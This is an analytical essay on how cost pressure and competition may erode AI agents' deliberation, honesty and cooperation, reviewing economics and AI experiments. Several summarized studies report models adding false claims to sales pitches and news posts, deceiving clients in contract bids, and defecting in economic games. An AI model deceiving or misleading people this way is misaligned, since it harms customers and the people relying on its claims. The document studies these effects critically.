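So far "agent" has stood for whatever people copy, but an operator choosing between two sets of instructions is making a very different choice from an investor choosing between two companies. *What Does AI Want?* (Boudry, 2026) discusses what selection acts on as part of an argument about deception. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in AI development acts on a model's parameters, its design and the training procedure, and not on whole systems struggling to survive. Boudry concludes that a deployed model gains nothing for itself by deceiving anyone. That seems true, but selection doesn't require the thing selected to have a stake in the outcome. Operators copy instructions that save money, even though the instructions gain nothing from being copied.

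The table gives rough times for one round of comparing and copying. They are guesses meant to show the differences in scale.

| What people choose between | Who chooses | One round | Who can restore a disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and effort settings | The operator | Hours to weeks | The operator, by changing them back |
| Agent products | The business that buys them | Months to years | The seller, or a buyer who asks for it |
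| Models on the market | Operators, when they switch or upgrade | Months | The developer, for all its operators at once |
| Training methods | The developer | Days to months | The developer |
| Companies | Customers and investors | Years | Owners, managers and regulators |

At *s* = 0.05, a disposition takes 86 rounds of selection to fall from 90% of agents to 10%. If an operator compares instructions every day, that takes about three months. If operators choose between models four times a year, it takes more than 21 years. If companies compete in yearly rounds, it takes 86 years, and the AI industry will have changed greatly by then.

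Selection is probably stronger, as well as faster, at the level of instructions than at the level of companies. Shorter reasoning directly lowers the operator's bill, so *s* could be large when operators compare settings. A company's profits depend on many things, and its agents' honesty may affect them only slightly.

This puts deliberation at greater risk than honesty. An operator can reduce deliberation at any time by lowering the effort setting. Honesty depends more on how the developer trained the model, and the model may refuse an operator's instructions to lie. MacAskill and Davidson make a similar point about character in a footnote. They say that many products built on the same few models could show a wider range of characters, but the companies that make the models ultimately decide how wide.

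Developers are under cost pressure too. Between releases, they try many training methods and keep those that do well on their tests, so a disposition can disappear before a model goes on sale. Operators can't select for a disposition that no available model has. But a developer that notices the loss can restore the disposition for thousands of operators in the next release, which no single operator could do.

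How much that restoration achieves depends on how fast operators undo it. Suppose a developer releases a model twice a year, and each release brings a costly disposition back to 90% of agents. At *s* = 0.2, operators who compare agents once a month will have reduced that share to about 70% by the next release, while those who compare them every week will have reduced it to below 3%.

### Slack and the survival of firms

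A company's slack is the room it has to be wasteful or generous and still survive. The economist Armen Alchian explained in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) why competition can leave firms some slack. Firms don't know the future, so they can't work out which course would bring the greatest profit. They survive if they make any profit at all, whether through foresight or luck.

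Whether an operator can afford a costly disposition in its agents depends on how much profit it makes. Suppose an operator has revenue of $10 million a year and spends $9 million. A habit of careful checking that costs $50,000 a year would reduce its profit from $1 million to $950,000, and the operator could keep the habit for as long as its owners accepted the lower profit. If the operator spent $9.97 million instead, the same habit would turn a $30,000 profit into a $20,000 loss.

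Alchian also gave imitation a large role in selection. Firms copy rivals that seem to be doing well, often without knowing which of the rival's practices made the difference. Imitation speeds up selection, because a practice can spread without any firm going bankrupt, but it also makes selection less accurate. If the most profitable operator happens to run honest agents, others may copy all of its instructions and end up with honest agents too. They may also copy a dishonest operator that was only lucky.

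### A test from the labour market

Economists have spent decades testing whether competition removes employers' prejudice, a disposition that costs money. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker described a prejudiced employer as one who treats a disliked group's wage *w* as if it were *w*(1 + *d*), where *d* measures the prejudice. Suppose two equally good workers ask for $20 and $18 an hour, and the cheaper one belongs to the disliked group. With *d* = 0.2, the employer counts the $18 as $21.60 and hires the other worker. Across 100 such hires, each working 2,000 hours a year, the prejudice costs the employer $400,000 a year.

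An employer without the prejudice could keep the $400,000 or use it to charge less and expand. Becker's argument implies that if enough such employers can enter a competitive market and grow, they will eventually drive out the prejudiced ones. The same reasoning applies to an honest agent that loses sales, although most people would welcome the result in Becker's case.

Some evidence supports him. Black and Strahan, in *The Division of Spoils* (2001), studied American banks after states removed rules that had protected them from competition. Men's pay fell by about 12% and women's by about 3%, and women's share of managerial jobs rose. Banks had apparently been sharing their protected profits mainly with men, and shared less when competition reduced those profits.

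Market selection seems to be slow, however. Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske, in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination* (2002), found that among American plants facing little competition, those that employed more women were more profitable, as one would expect if the others were giving up profit to discriminate. But they found little sign that, over five years, the plants with fewer women grew more slowly or that other firms bought them out.

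The effect is easier to see in new firms, which have less slack. *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (Weber and Zulehner, 2014) followed Austrian start-ups. Firms that employed few women by the standards of their industry failed sooner, and those that survived hired more women over time. *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (Pager, 2016) followed up on New York employers from a 2004 hiring experiment. By 2010, 36% of those that had discriminated against Black applicants had closed, compared with 17% of the rest. The sample was small, and badly run firms may both discriminate more and fail more often.

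Competition has not eliminated hiring discrimination either. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest companies in the United States. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back, and a minority of the companies accounted for much of the gap. This was 65 years after Becker's book. Some of the discrimination may not have cost the companies anything, for example if their customers shared the prejudice. In that case Becker's argument would not predict that it would disappear.

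AI agents should lose a disposition that adds to computing costs faster than employers lost their prejudices. The cost of a prejudice doesn't appear on any invoice, and changing the prejudice may require new managers or owners. An operator sees its token spending every month and can reduce it by changing a setting. Honesty that loses sales is more like prejudice in the labour market, because its cost is also hard to see. Few shops record which true answers lost them a customer, so operators may pay for honesty for years without knowing it.

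### Whether competition washes out choices of character

MacAskill and Davidson discuss the objection that competition could override a developer's choice of character, which they call the "core counterargument" to their own view. Competition may push developers towards AIs that are as helpful as possible, rarely refuse and perhaps flatter their users, or customers may demand characters they can adjust. Human instructions then limit whatever character is left. A person set on an unethical plan can ignore the AI's objections, split the plan into innocent-looking tasks or retrain the model.

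They accept that these forces matter but think developers still have significant freedom. Their first reason is that the constraints are loose. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok have noticeably different characters, and companies with very different cultures succeed. In future there may be only a handful of leading companies, or a single one with no close competitor. If AI develops very quickly, there may not be time for competition to eliminate choices that make only a small difference to profits. People also often have no fixed idea of what they want from an AI. Someone who asks how to decide on a vote might be happy with many kinds of answer.

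The studies of discrimination support this for companies, since even a costly prejudice lasted for decades in firms with slack. The differences between today's models are weaker evidence, because users can notice them and some may pick a model for its character, which would make that character useful rather than costly. A shortage of time also weakens the market's good effects. Customers need time to discover that a model misleads them, and a company that rises quickly may never face consequences for it. If a few companies copy one another, they can also all drop the same disposition at once, leaving no rival to show that it was worth having.

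Another of their reasons is that early choices influence what is possible later (path-dependence). The public has no settled view yet of how AIs should behave. People who get used to AIs with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with something vile, and companies will have to respond. But if people get used to AIs that do anything legal, companies will build those. Early choices also affect later laws, the data that developers train on, and the next models, which the current ones will help to build.

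In the copying model, public expectations change *s*. Honesty that loses a sale today could bring in customers once people expect honest agents and avoid the others. But the public can form expectations only about behaviour it sees. It may come to insist that an AI never helps with a crime, but it can't insist that an agent weigh several alternatives before refusing a refund, because nobody outside the company knows how many it weighed. Path-dependence can also keep a lost disposition from returning. If this year's models have stopped questioning their instructions and they write the training data for next year's, the new models may inherit the defect.

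MacAskill and Davidson also argue that some changes to an AI's character would do a lot of good and have almost no downside. Constitutional crises are rare, so the market puts no direct pressure on how an AI behaves in one. Other good behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their values, may annoy people a little without driving them away.

A disposition that only mildly annoys users may still be removed, because developers can measure effects that no user would notice. Suppose 80% of users come back the following week, and a developer tries two versions of a model on a million people each. Chance alone will usually make the two return rates differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. If one version encourages users to reflect, and this lowers its return rate by 0.3 points, the developer will clearly see the drop, and someone will have to argue for keeping the encouragement.

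Cost pressure doesn't remove a disposition that affects behaviour only in a rare crisis, but the market doesn't maintain it either, because the disposition is almost never used. For example, if a change to the training removed a model's refusal to help with a coup, customers would have no reason to complain until someone attempted one.

A disposition that costs little is still easier to keep, because the people who want to keep it don't have to argue with the sales department. They do have to test for it every time the model changes. If a simulated crisis uses 20,000 output tokens at $10 per million, running 10,000 simulations costs $2,000 per release, and operators' monthly comparisons of agents would give the developer no reason to run them.

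## Deliberation: what happens when agents think less

Both operators and developers can save money at once by making agents think less. The other effects of this change vary between experiments. In some, models that think less give less honest advice, while in others they share more with the other players in a game.

### Two ways of pricing thought

A reasoning budget limits how much a model thinks at run time. The operator can pick an effort level, tell the model how long to think, or have the software cut off the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens. None of these methods changes the model, so the operator can raise the budget later. But models don't always keep to a budget. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) reports that models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning often keep reasoning even when the prompt tells them to answer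 directly.

A length penalty works during training. The model attempts the same problem several times, the developer's software gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely in future. In its simplest form, the reward is:

reward = correctness − λ × tokens

The reward is correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty of λ (lambda) per token. At λ = 0.00005, a right answer gets a reward of 0.85 after 3,000 tokens and 0.75 after 5,000, so training favours the shorter one. A check that takes 2,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.1, so training favours it only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. Suppose a support agent uses those tokens to check whether the address it is about to read out belongs to someone other than the caller. The check protects a third party,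 but if the complaint counts as resolved either way, it doesn't raise the chance of a correct answer.

The penalty for using tokens need not match their price. At $10 per million tokens, the 2,000-token check costs 2 cents, so a whole correct answer is worth only 20 cents under a penalty that trades the check against a tenth of one. A shop that loses $5 of an employee's time on every unresolved complaint would save money by running the check if it raised the success rate by more than 0.4 percentage points. But a developer trains one model for thousands of operators, and a penalty that suits questions where mistakes cost little can remove checks that operators with expensive mistakes would have paid for.

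A developer can also deduct points for harm to other people, but training will then preserve the check only if the model learns which tasks need it. Suppose one training task in 100 would harm someone, the check always catches it, and the developer deducts 1 point for the harm. Checking every task lowers the score by 0.1 per task and avoids an average deduction of 0.01, so training still removes the check. If the model can recognise the risky tasks at a glance and checks only those, it gains 0.9 points on each of them.

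Developers have good reason to penalise length. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) notes that some reasoning models have produced over 10,000 tokens to add 2 and 3. Its method reduces the penalty per token on harder problems, with difficulty estimated from the share of the model's own attempts that succeed. The penalty applies in full if all 16 attempts at a problem succeed and falls to a sixteenth if only one does. A small mathematics model trained this way used about half as many tokens as before with little loss of accuracy, and only 21% of those tokens went to the easiest half of the problems.

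However, a task's difficulty is a poor guide to what is at stake for other people. A support agent may handle nearly every refund request correctly by the shop's measure, including one from a customer who has misunderstood the offer. This kind of penalty is highest for extra thinking on such requests.

Length penalties can now remove most of a model's reasoning. Zeng and colleagues cut one model's average output on four mathematics tests from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while its accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%. A smaller model's accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points. According to Zhu and Li, this research mainly measures accuracy and token count. The tests in their tables mostly cover mathematics, science and coding, and only one method was tested on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The tests therefore rarely show how removing reasoning affects anything other than task performance.

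### Longer reasoning and more honest advice

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested how reasoning affects models' honesty, using dilemmas in which honesty leaves the person asking for advice worse off. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and telling the truth means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model has to choose between crediting the teammate and accepting the praise. The study compared each model's immediate choice with its choice after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or for an unrestricted length.

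Yuan and colleagues tested six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families. Without reasoning, the models leaned towards honesty in about 80% of cases, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made honest recommendations more likely, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Deliberation tends to have the opposite effect on people. In the experiments that Yuan and colleagues cite, subjects under time pressure were more honest than those with time to think.

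Yuan and colleagues doubt that a model needs time to work out the case for honesty. They took reasoning written by one of the Gemma models, cut off the end wherever it gave the decision away, and asked a second model to predict the recommendation. The second model was right about 97% of the time for honest recommendations but only 53% of the time for deceptive ones, where guessing would have scored 50%. Many of the reasoning texts read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

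They propose instead that deceptive answers are less stable. When they reworded a dilemma, ran it again or added random noise to the model's internal calculations, deceptive answers turned into honest ones far more often than the reverse. They picture a model's possible answers as a landscape in which honesty takes up a large region and deception a few small pockets. Reasoning moves the model around this landscape, so a model that starts in a pocket is likely to leave it and end up in the large region.

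To test this explanation, they blended the internal states from pairs of runs that had reached the same answer. With one Gemma model, the shared answer stayed more likely than not along all 192 paths between honest runs, but along only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. A small Qwen model showed no such gap until they added noise. The explanation is therefore plausible for some models but far from established for all.

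If the benefit comes from reasoning at some length, whatever the sentences contain, a developer can't safely cut reasoning by keeping the useful sentences and deleting the rest. But a little reasoning may be enough. For Gemini 3 Flash, the most capable model in the study, reasoning improved honesty, but whether the effort was low, medium or high hardly mattered. An operator who moved that model from high effort to low would save money and lose almost no honesty on these dilemmas.

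The experiment measures what models recommend, not what they do. A model that advises a user to credit a teammate might still leave out a warranty's exclusions when acting as a sales agent. In the dilemmas, the loss also falls on the user, who misses out on the raise, whereas an honest sales agent costs the operator money, and the operator chooses the agent.

### Safety on a token budget

Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, varied the budget more directly. They started with two small models that could already reason to a requested length. They added "Think for n tokens" to each training prompt, with *n* chosen at random up to 4,000. The reward combined a length penalty with a safety score from another model. They then tested the models at 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens.

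As the reasoning budget grew, scores on science questions and law-school admission questions rose steadily across the whole range, while scores on competition mathematics levelled off after about 2,048 tokens. Longer reasoning also produced more safe answers on 60 prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful help. At 512 tokens, the safety-trained model answered only about 40% of these prompts safely.

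This is fairly good news for safety on hard problems, because an operator who cuts the token budget will see the agent's work get worse and have a reason to stop cutting. That protection ends once a larger budget no longer makes the agent much better at the task. An operator whose tasks resemble competition mathematics would gain little by paying for more than 2,048 tokens, even if the next 1,500 made the agent harder to trick.

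The scores are rough because they rest on one answer to each of 60 prompts, so a change in three answers moves a score by five percentage points. The models had 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), making them far smaller than those most operators buy. A larger model may need only a few tokens to recognise a harmful request.

Thinking also helps the people who supervise an agent. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that overseers can judge a model's behaviour better from longer reasoning, and that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one and be easier to follow, though this takes more computing.

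### Games in which reasoning models share less

Evidence on the other side comes from economic games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public goods game with four players. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a common pot, which is doubled and split equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, so each player always ends up with more points by keeping them. Yet each player ends up with 200 points if everyone contributes, compared with 100 if nobody does.

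They also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to give the other 100 points, which double when given. The table shows how often models chose to contribute or give points over 100 trials of each game.

| Models compared (without reasoning / with reasoning) | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 / 20 | 95 / 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 2 | 96 / 3 |
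| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99 / 93 | 100 / 96 |

The size of the drop depends heavily on the developer. DeepSeek's model was already selfish without reasoning, while Claude stayed generous even with reasoning. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since OpenAI trained o1 differently from GPT-4o.

Li and Shirado therefore made GPT-4o itself reason before choosing. It contributed 96% of the time with one reasoning step but 33% of the time with fifteen, and most of the fall came within the first five or six steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by 58%. In one trial, the model broke the decision into five steps, the last of which was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the prompt had not told it to look after itself.

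Another of their games comes closer to protecting a third party. The model sees one player take points from another and can give up 6 of its own points to fine the taker 30. GPT-4o imposed the fine in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in only 59. But DeepSeek's reasoning model imposed it more often than its non-reasoning model, 100 times versus 95. So reasoning doesn't consistently make models less likely to protect a third party, even when they lose points by doing so.

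The selfish reasoning could raise an agent's own earnings. When GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds in mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by keeping its points while they contributed. An owner who compared the two models inside such a group would pick o1. But all-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points in total earnings, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups.

### What later experiments found

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap in a longer public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds and could join a group whose members rewarded or fined one another. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no special training in reasoning, contributed 18.7 of its 20 points on average, and o1-mini contributed 5.4.

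Within a single reasoning model, though, more thinking went with more giving. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed an average of 9.3 points at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting was run only once, and about 30% of the contributions in that run were five points or fewer, compared with 7% at low effort. The higher average therefore combines very generous and very selfish choices.

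In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Gemini models played a prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar the other player was to them. They cooperated at broadly the same rates at every reasoning effort setting. High effort mainly made them switch more abruptly from defecting to cooperating as similarity increased.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without written reasoning in games of up to 500 rounds. Removing the reasoning generally protected cooperation when the models could see a long history. In the game where reasoning reduced cooperation most, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated without reasoning but cooperated only 6.9% of the time with it. The models often listed the other player's past betrayals in their reasoning, which may have made retaliation easier to justify. When the researchers replaced most of the history with invented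 rounds of cooperation, the models largely returned to cooperating.

They also trained a small Mistral model on examples of reasoning about long-run benefits. The examples came from one game, but the model also became more cooperative in three others. In a game about trust, when the model could see 80 past rounds, cooperation rose from 35% to 100%. Since 98% of the examples ended in a cooperative choice, the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to reason differently. Even so, the same amount of reasoning can have opposite effects depending on what the model reasons about.

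Newer models look better than o1. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The models reciprocated, cooperating 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with one that exploited them.

The last round is more revealing because the partner cannot retaliate afterward. With generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated with a partner that had a good reputation, but when the partner had a bad reputation, its choice depended partly on the partner's facial expression.

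De Melo and colleagues also tried a game in which cooperating is best for a player whatever the other one does. Older models without built-in reasoning cooperated about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match their partner. The newer ones always cooperated. So a model that thinks poorly can fail to cooperate even when cooperation is in its own interest. Even when the researchers reduced the newer models' thinking, those models still did better than the older ones, which suggests some of the improvement came from training rather than thinking during the game.

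### What could reconcile the results

Honesty and generosity are different dispositions, which resolves part of the conflict between the two sets of experiments. A player who keeps its 100 points hasn't lied to anyone, so a model could become both more honest and less generous as it thinks for longer.

The rest may come from how the model interprets the task. In the dilemmas, a person asks for advice about a colleague or a competition, and developers train models to give such people honest answers. In a single round of a public goods game, the prompt describes no stakes other than points, and economics textbooks explain that keeping them earns more. Reasoning may mostly bring a model closer to the answer that the situation seems to call for. That would also explain why newer models cooperate with generous partners over 20 rounds, when cooperation earns more, and why GPT-5.2 stops cooperating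 in the last round.

It can't be the whole explanation, since Claude 4.6 faced the same last round and cooperated. How a developer trained the model evidently affects which answer its reasoning leads to. Li and Shirado also guess that some models acted selfishly because some of today's reasoning techniques have roots in programs built to beat people at poker. In poker, one player's gain is always another's loss, and models may apply the same reasoning to games where everyone could gain.

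An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one model the same choice in two versions, one described as a person's dilemma and the other as a game for points, and varying only the amount of reasoning within each version. If longer reasoning made the model kinder in the first version and more selfish in the second, the description would explain much of the disagreement.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two. A support agent talks to a person, as in the dilemmas, but its instructions may tell it to keep refunds low, which is closer to playing for points. More thinking could then help it notice a misleading sentence in its draft, or find a clause in the rules that lets the shop refuse a fair claim. Cutting its thinking budget would make it worse at both, so the token count alone can't show whether customers would gain or lose.

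### When deliberation pays for itself

Cost pressure is least likely to remove deliberation when the problem is hard, someone checks the answer, and whoever pays for the tokens also pays for mistakes. Suppose a customer reports two identical charges of $60, and the support agent spends 2,000 tokens, or 2 cents, finding out whether the customer bought two of the same item. The check saves money if it prevents more than one mistaken refund in every 3,000 such cases. Even an operator that doesn't value careful thought for its own sake should keep the check, provided it can see mistaken refunds in its records.

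The same 2 cents are harder to justify when the agent spends them checking whether a customer is owed more than they asked for. The shop pays for the tokens and, if the customer is owed more, for the larger refund. This deliberation only costs the shop money, unless a regulator looks at underpaid refunds or customers find out and leave.

Both checks may still survive if they come from one habit. An agent that reads every account carefully because mistaken refunds are expensive will sometimes notice an underpayment too. Reducing the agent's thinking equally on every account threatens both checks, but the operator has a reason to stop when mistaken refunds increase. If a developer instead trains the agent to think only where its own score is at risk, it can keep catching mistaken refunds while no longer noticing underpayments.

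## Honesty and cooperation when agents compete

Careful checking can recover its cost by catching mistakes the operator would otherwise pay for. Honesty usually benefits the operator through how other people respond, such as when a customer comes back or a supplier agrees to another deal. Whether honesty survives competition therefore depends heavily on what those people can find out about the agent's conduct.

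### When honesty pays

The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), asked how honest people could survive among others who cheat whenever they can get away with it. He argued that people can often recognise an honest disposition, partly because strong feelings show in the face and are hard to fake. Honest people can then choose one another for ventures in which nobody could catch a cheat, and earn profits that known cheats don't get.

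Suppose two agents make a deal for their owners. If both are honest, each owner gains $4. If one cheats, its owner gains $6 and the other owner gets nothing. If both cheat, each owner gains $2. A cheat therefore earns $2 more than an honest agent would with the same partner. When nobody can tell honest agents from cheats, operators who copy the higher earners will eliminate honesty. If everyone can tell them apart for free, honest agents deal only with each other and earn $4, while cheats are left to deal with each other and earn $2, so operators copy the honest agents and cheating disappears.

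Now suppose it costs $1 to check a partner. An honest agent that checks earns $3. If a share *h* of agents is honest, an honest agent that doesn't check earns $4*h* on average, so checking is worthwhile only when *h* is below 75%. Below that point, honest agents check, earn more than the cheats and become more common. Above it, they stop checking, the cheats can exploit them again, and the honest share falls. The population settles at about 75% honest.

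When a check costs *c* dollars, up to $2, the share of honest agents settles at 1 − *c*/4, which is 90% for a 40-cent check. Above $2, honest agents disappear because they do worse than cheats whether they check or not.

AI agents have no involuntary signs of lying, such as blushing, and they can produce a sincere-sounding sentence for a fraction of a cent. But many operators use the same model, so a buyer who tests it once learns something about all the agents built on it. The buyer still can't be sure how a particular shop's agent will behave, because the shop's instructions can change that.

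An agent that would cheat a stranger can still profit from being honest with a partner it may deal with again. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but once a partner notices a cheat, both sides cheat in every later deal. If partners notice every cheat, honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when the chance of dealing again, *δ*, is at least 50%. If they notice only some, they have to notice at least a share (1 − *δ*)/*δ* of them for honesty to be as profitable, which is one in nine at *δ* = 0.9. Reputation lowers the threshold further, because a customer who discovers one lie and writes a bad review can lose the agent many sales.

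### What competition does to people

Adam Smith thought markets would civilise people, while Karl Marx and Thorstein Veblen expected them to encourage dishonesty and other ills. Laboratory experiments have given conflicting results. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) reports 45 online experiments, each designed by a different research team with a competitive and a non-competitive version. The teams decided how to create competition and what to count as moral behaviour, and the organisers randomly assigned 18,123 people to the different versions.

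Overall, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by 0.086 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who had competed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who had not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

The results also varied between designs much more than chance would explain. Four designs showed a clear negative effect and one showed a clear positive effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.17 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams had rated most highly showed no clear overall effect.

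This calls for caution about the AI experiments that follow, since each tests only one or a few designs. The study also measured how people react to competition within a single session. Nobody copied the highest earners, so the study can't show what selection would do over many rounds.

### Training on what audiences choose

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of a text, and GPT-4o-mini, playing an audience of 20 different people, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to remain truthful.

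GPT-4o compared the texts with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles, and flagged false or misleading claims. The table shows some of the results. In the last column, 50% means that the trained model did no better than the untrained one.

| Texts and model | Trained on | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change | Wins against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
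| Sales pitches, Qwen | Choices | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% | 50.1% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | Choices and comments | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% | 55.9% |
| Campaign statements, Qwen | Choices | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% | 52.4% |
| News posts, Qwen | Choices and comments | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% | 57.5% |
| News posts, Llama | Choices and comments | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% | 52.4% |

The relative changes can make the effects look larger than they are. El and Zou summarise the sales results as 6.3% more sales alongside 14% more deceptive marketing. The 14% comes from Llama and amounts to about three extra misleading pitches in 1,024. The 6.3% comes from training the same model on choices alone, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

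Misleading claims also cannot explain most of Llama's success. After Llama was trained on choices and comments, the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose by 0.3 percentage points, and its win rate was 5.9 points above an even split. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, at least 5.6 of those 5.9 points must have come from something else, such as livelier writing.

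Qwen's sales pitches are the most informative case, because misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen, but sales barely increased. The rise could be due to chance, since two samples of that size would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time even if training had no effect. If the rise is real, the audience didn't reward it, so training seems more likely to have eroded honesty as a by-product than to have selected for deception.

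That could happen because a model that learns to sound more enthusiastic may also start adding details that aren't in the product description, as one of El and Zou's examples suggests. The description of a watch case didn't mention silicone, and neither did the untrained model. After training on choices, the model advertised "high-quality materials". After training on both choices and comments, it advertised soft and flexible silicone.

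The results for Qwen's news posts are much harder to attribute to chance. After training, about 49 in 1,024 posts contained invented or distorted facts, up from about 17, and readers preferred the trained model. In one post, it raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. But Llama invented less after the same training and readers also preferred it more often, so pleasing them didn't require invention. The two models' rates of invention started far apart but ended at 4.8% for Qwen and 5.5% for Llama. That could be a coincidence, or these readers may have tolerated a certain amount of invention without wanting more.

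The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education and income instead of a short biography. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by an average of 18%, but average disinformation in campaign statements didn't change.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and people preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. The sales gain therefore carries over to humans, but this doesn't show that humans reward false claims. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise made-up claims, because they can draw on outside knowledge.

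### Bids that the client can't check

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy" when agents compete and revise their own strategies. In each of its 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a contract. Each has a private profile with its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o, as the client, picks a winner from the bidders' statements alone. Another GPT-4o agent, which can see the profiles, counts the false claims. After a session, a bidder reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions.

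The revision helped all six models win. When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5 won 6% of its bids before the revision and 48% afterwards. The share of its turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%, and this share also rose for the other five models.

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a rare newcomer with a different strategy does worse. To test whether deception is stable, the researchers would have needed a population of deceivers with a few honest agents, and enough rounds of copying to see whether honesty spread. In this experiment, each agent revised its instructions only once, and nobody copied the successful agents or dropped the others. Ying and colleagues chose a single revision to isolate its immediate effect from long-term drift, which is sensible for studying one revision but can't show which strategy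 would last.

The agents' rate of deception also had little room to rise. Without permission to deceive, they said at least one false thing in 84% to 94% of sessions before any revision and in 90% to 98% afterwards. Most of the deception therefore came from putting these models in a contest where their only goal was to win the client's approval. Longer reasoning made models' advice more honest in Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas, but the reasoning models here deceived the client about as often as the others.

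In another condition, Ying and colleagues steered the revisions towards honesty. These agents won often, and Gemini won every bid. But Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised freely. Ying and colleagues interpret this as extra rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of distinct deceptive claims. Either the auditor counted claims that weren't deceptive, or the agents steered towards honesty weren't honest. Either way, the experiment doesn't fairly test whether an honest bidder can win.

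Their evidence that deception transfers better to new situations is more interesting. They took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all nine with deceptive strategies, while Qwen won two-thirds with its honesty-guided one. The test was small, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. A dishonest bidder can promise faster delivery in any industry, whereas an honest bidder has to find something true that the particular client wants.

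The simulated client could not ask for references, put penalties in the contract or refuse to hire a bidder that had missed its last deadline, as a real client might. In Frank's terms, checking was too difficult for honesty to have any chance of benefiting a bidder.

### Selection in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* comes much closer to the copying model. Each run had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with different instructions. In each of 25 rounds, all of them answered the same arithmetic question. They started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, they lost nothing for mistakes but paid 1 unit for every output token.

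When an agent went bankrupt, Claude wrote its replacement's instructions by modifying those of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents didn't know the payment rules and received no feedback, so they couldn't adapt on purpose.

The experiment also had a neutral condition without payments or bankruptcies, in which the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Claude might tend to make instructions longer or more careful whenever it rewrites them, and without this comparison that tendency could be mistaken for an effect of selection. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

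| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

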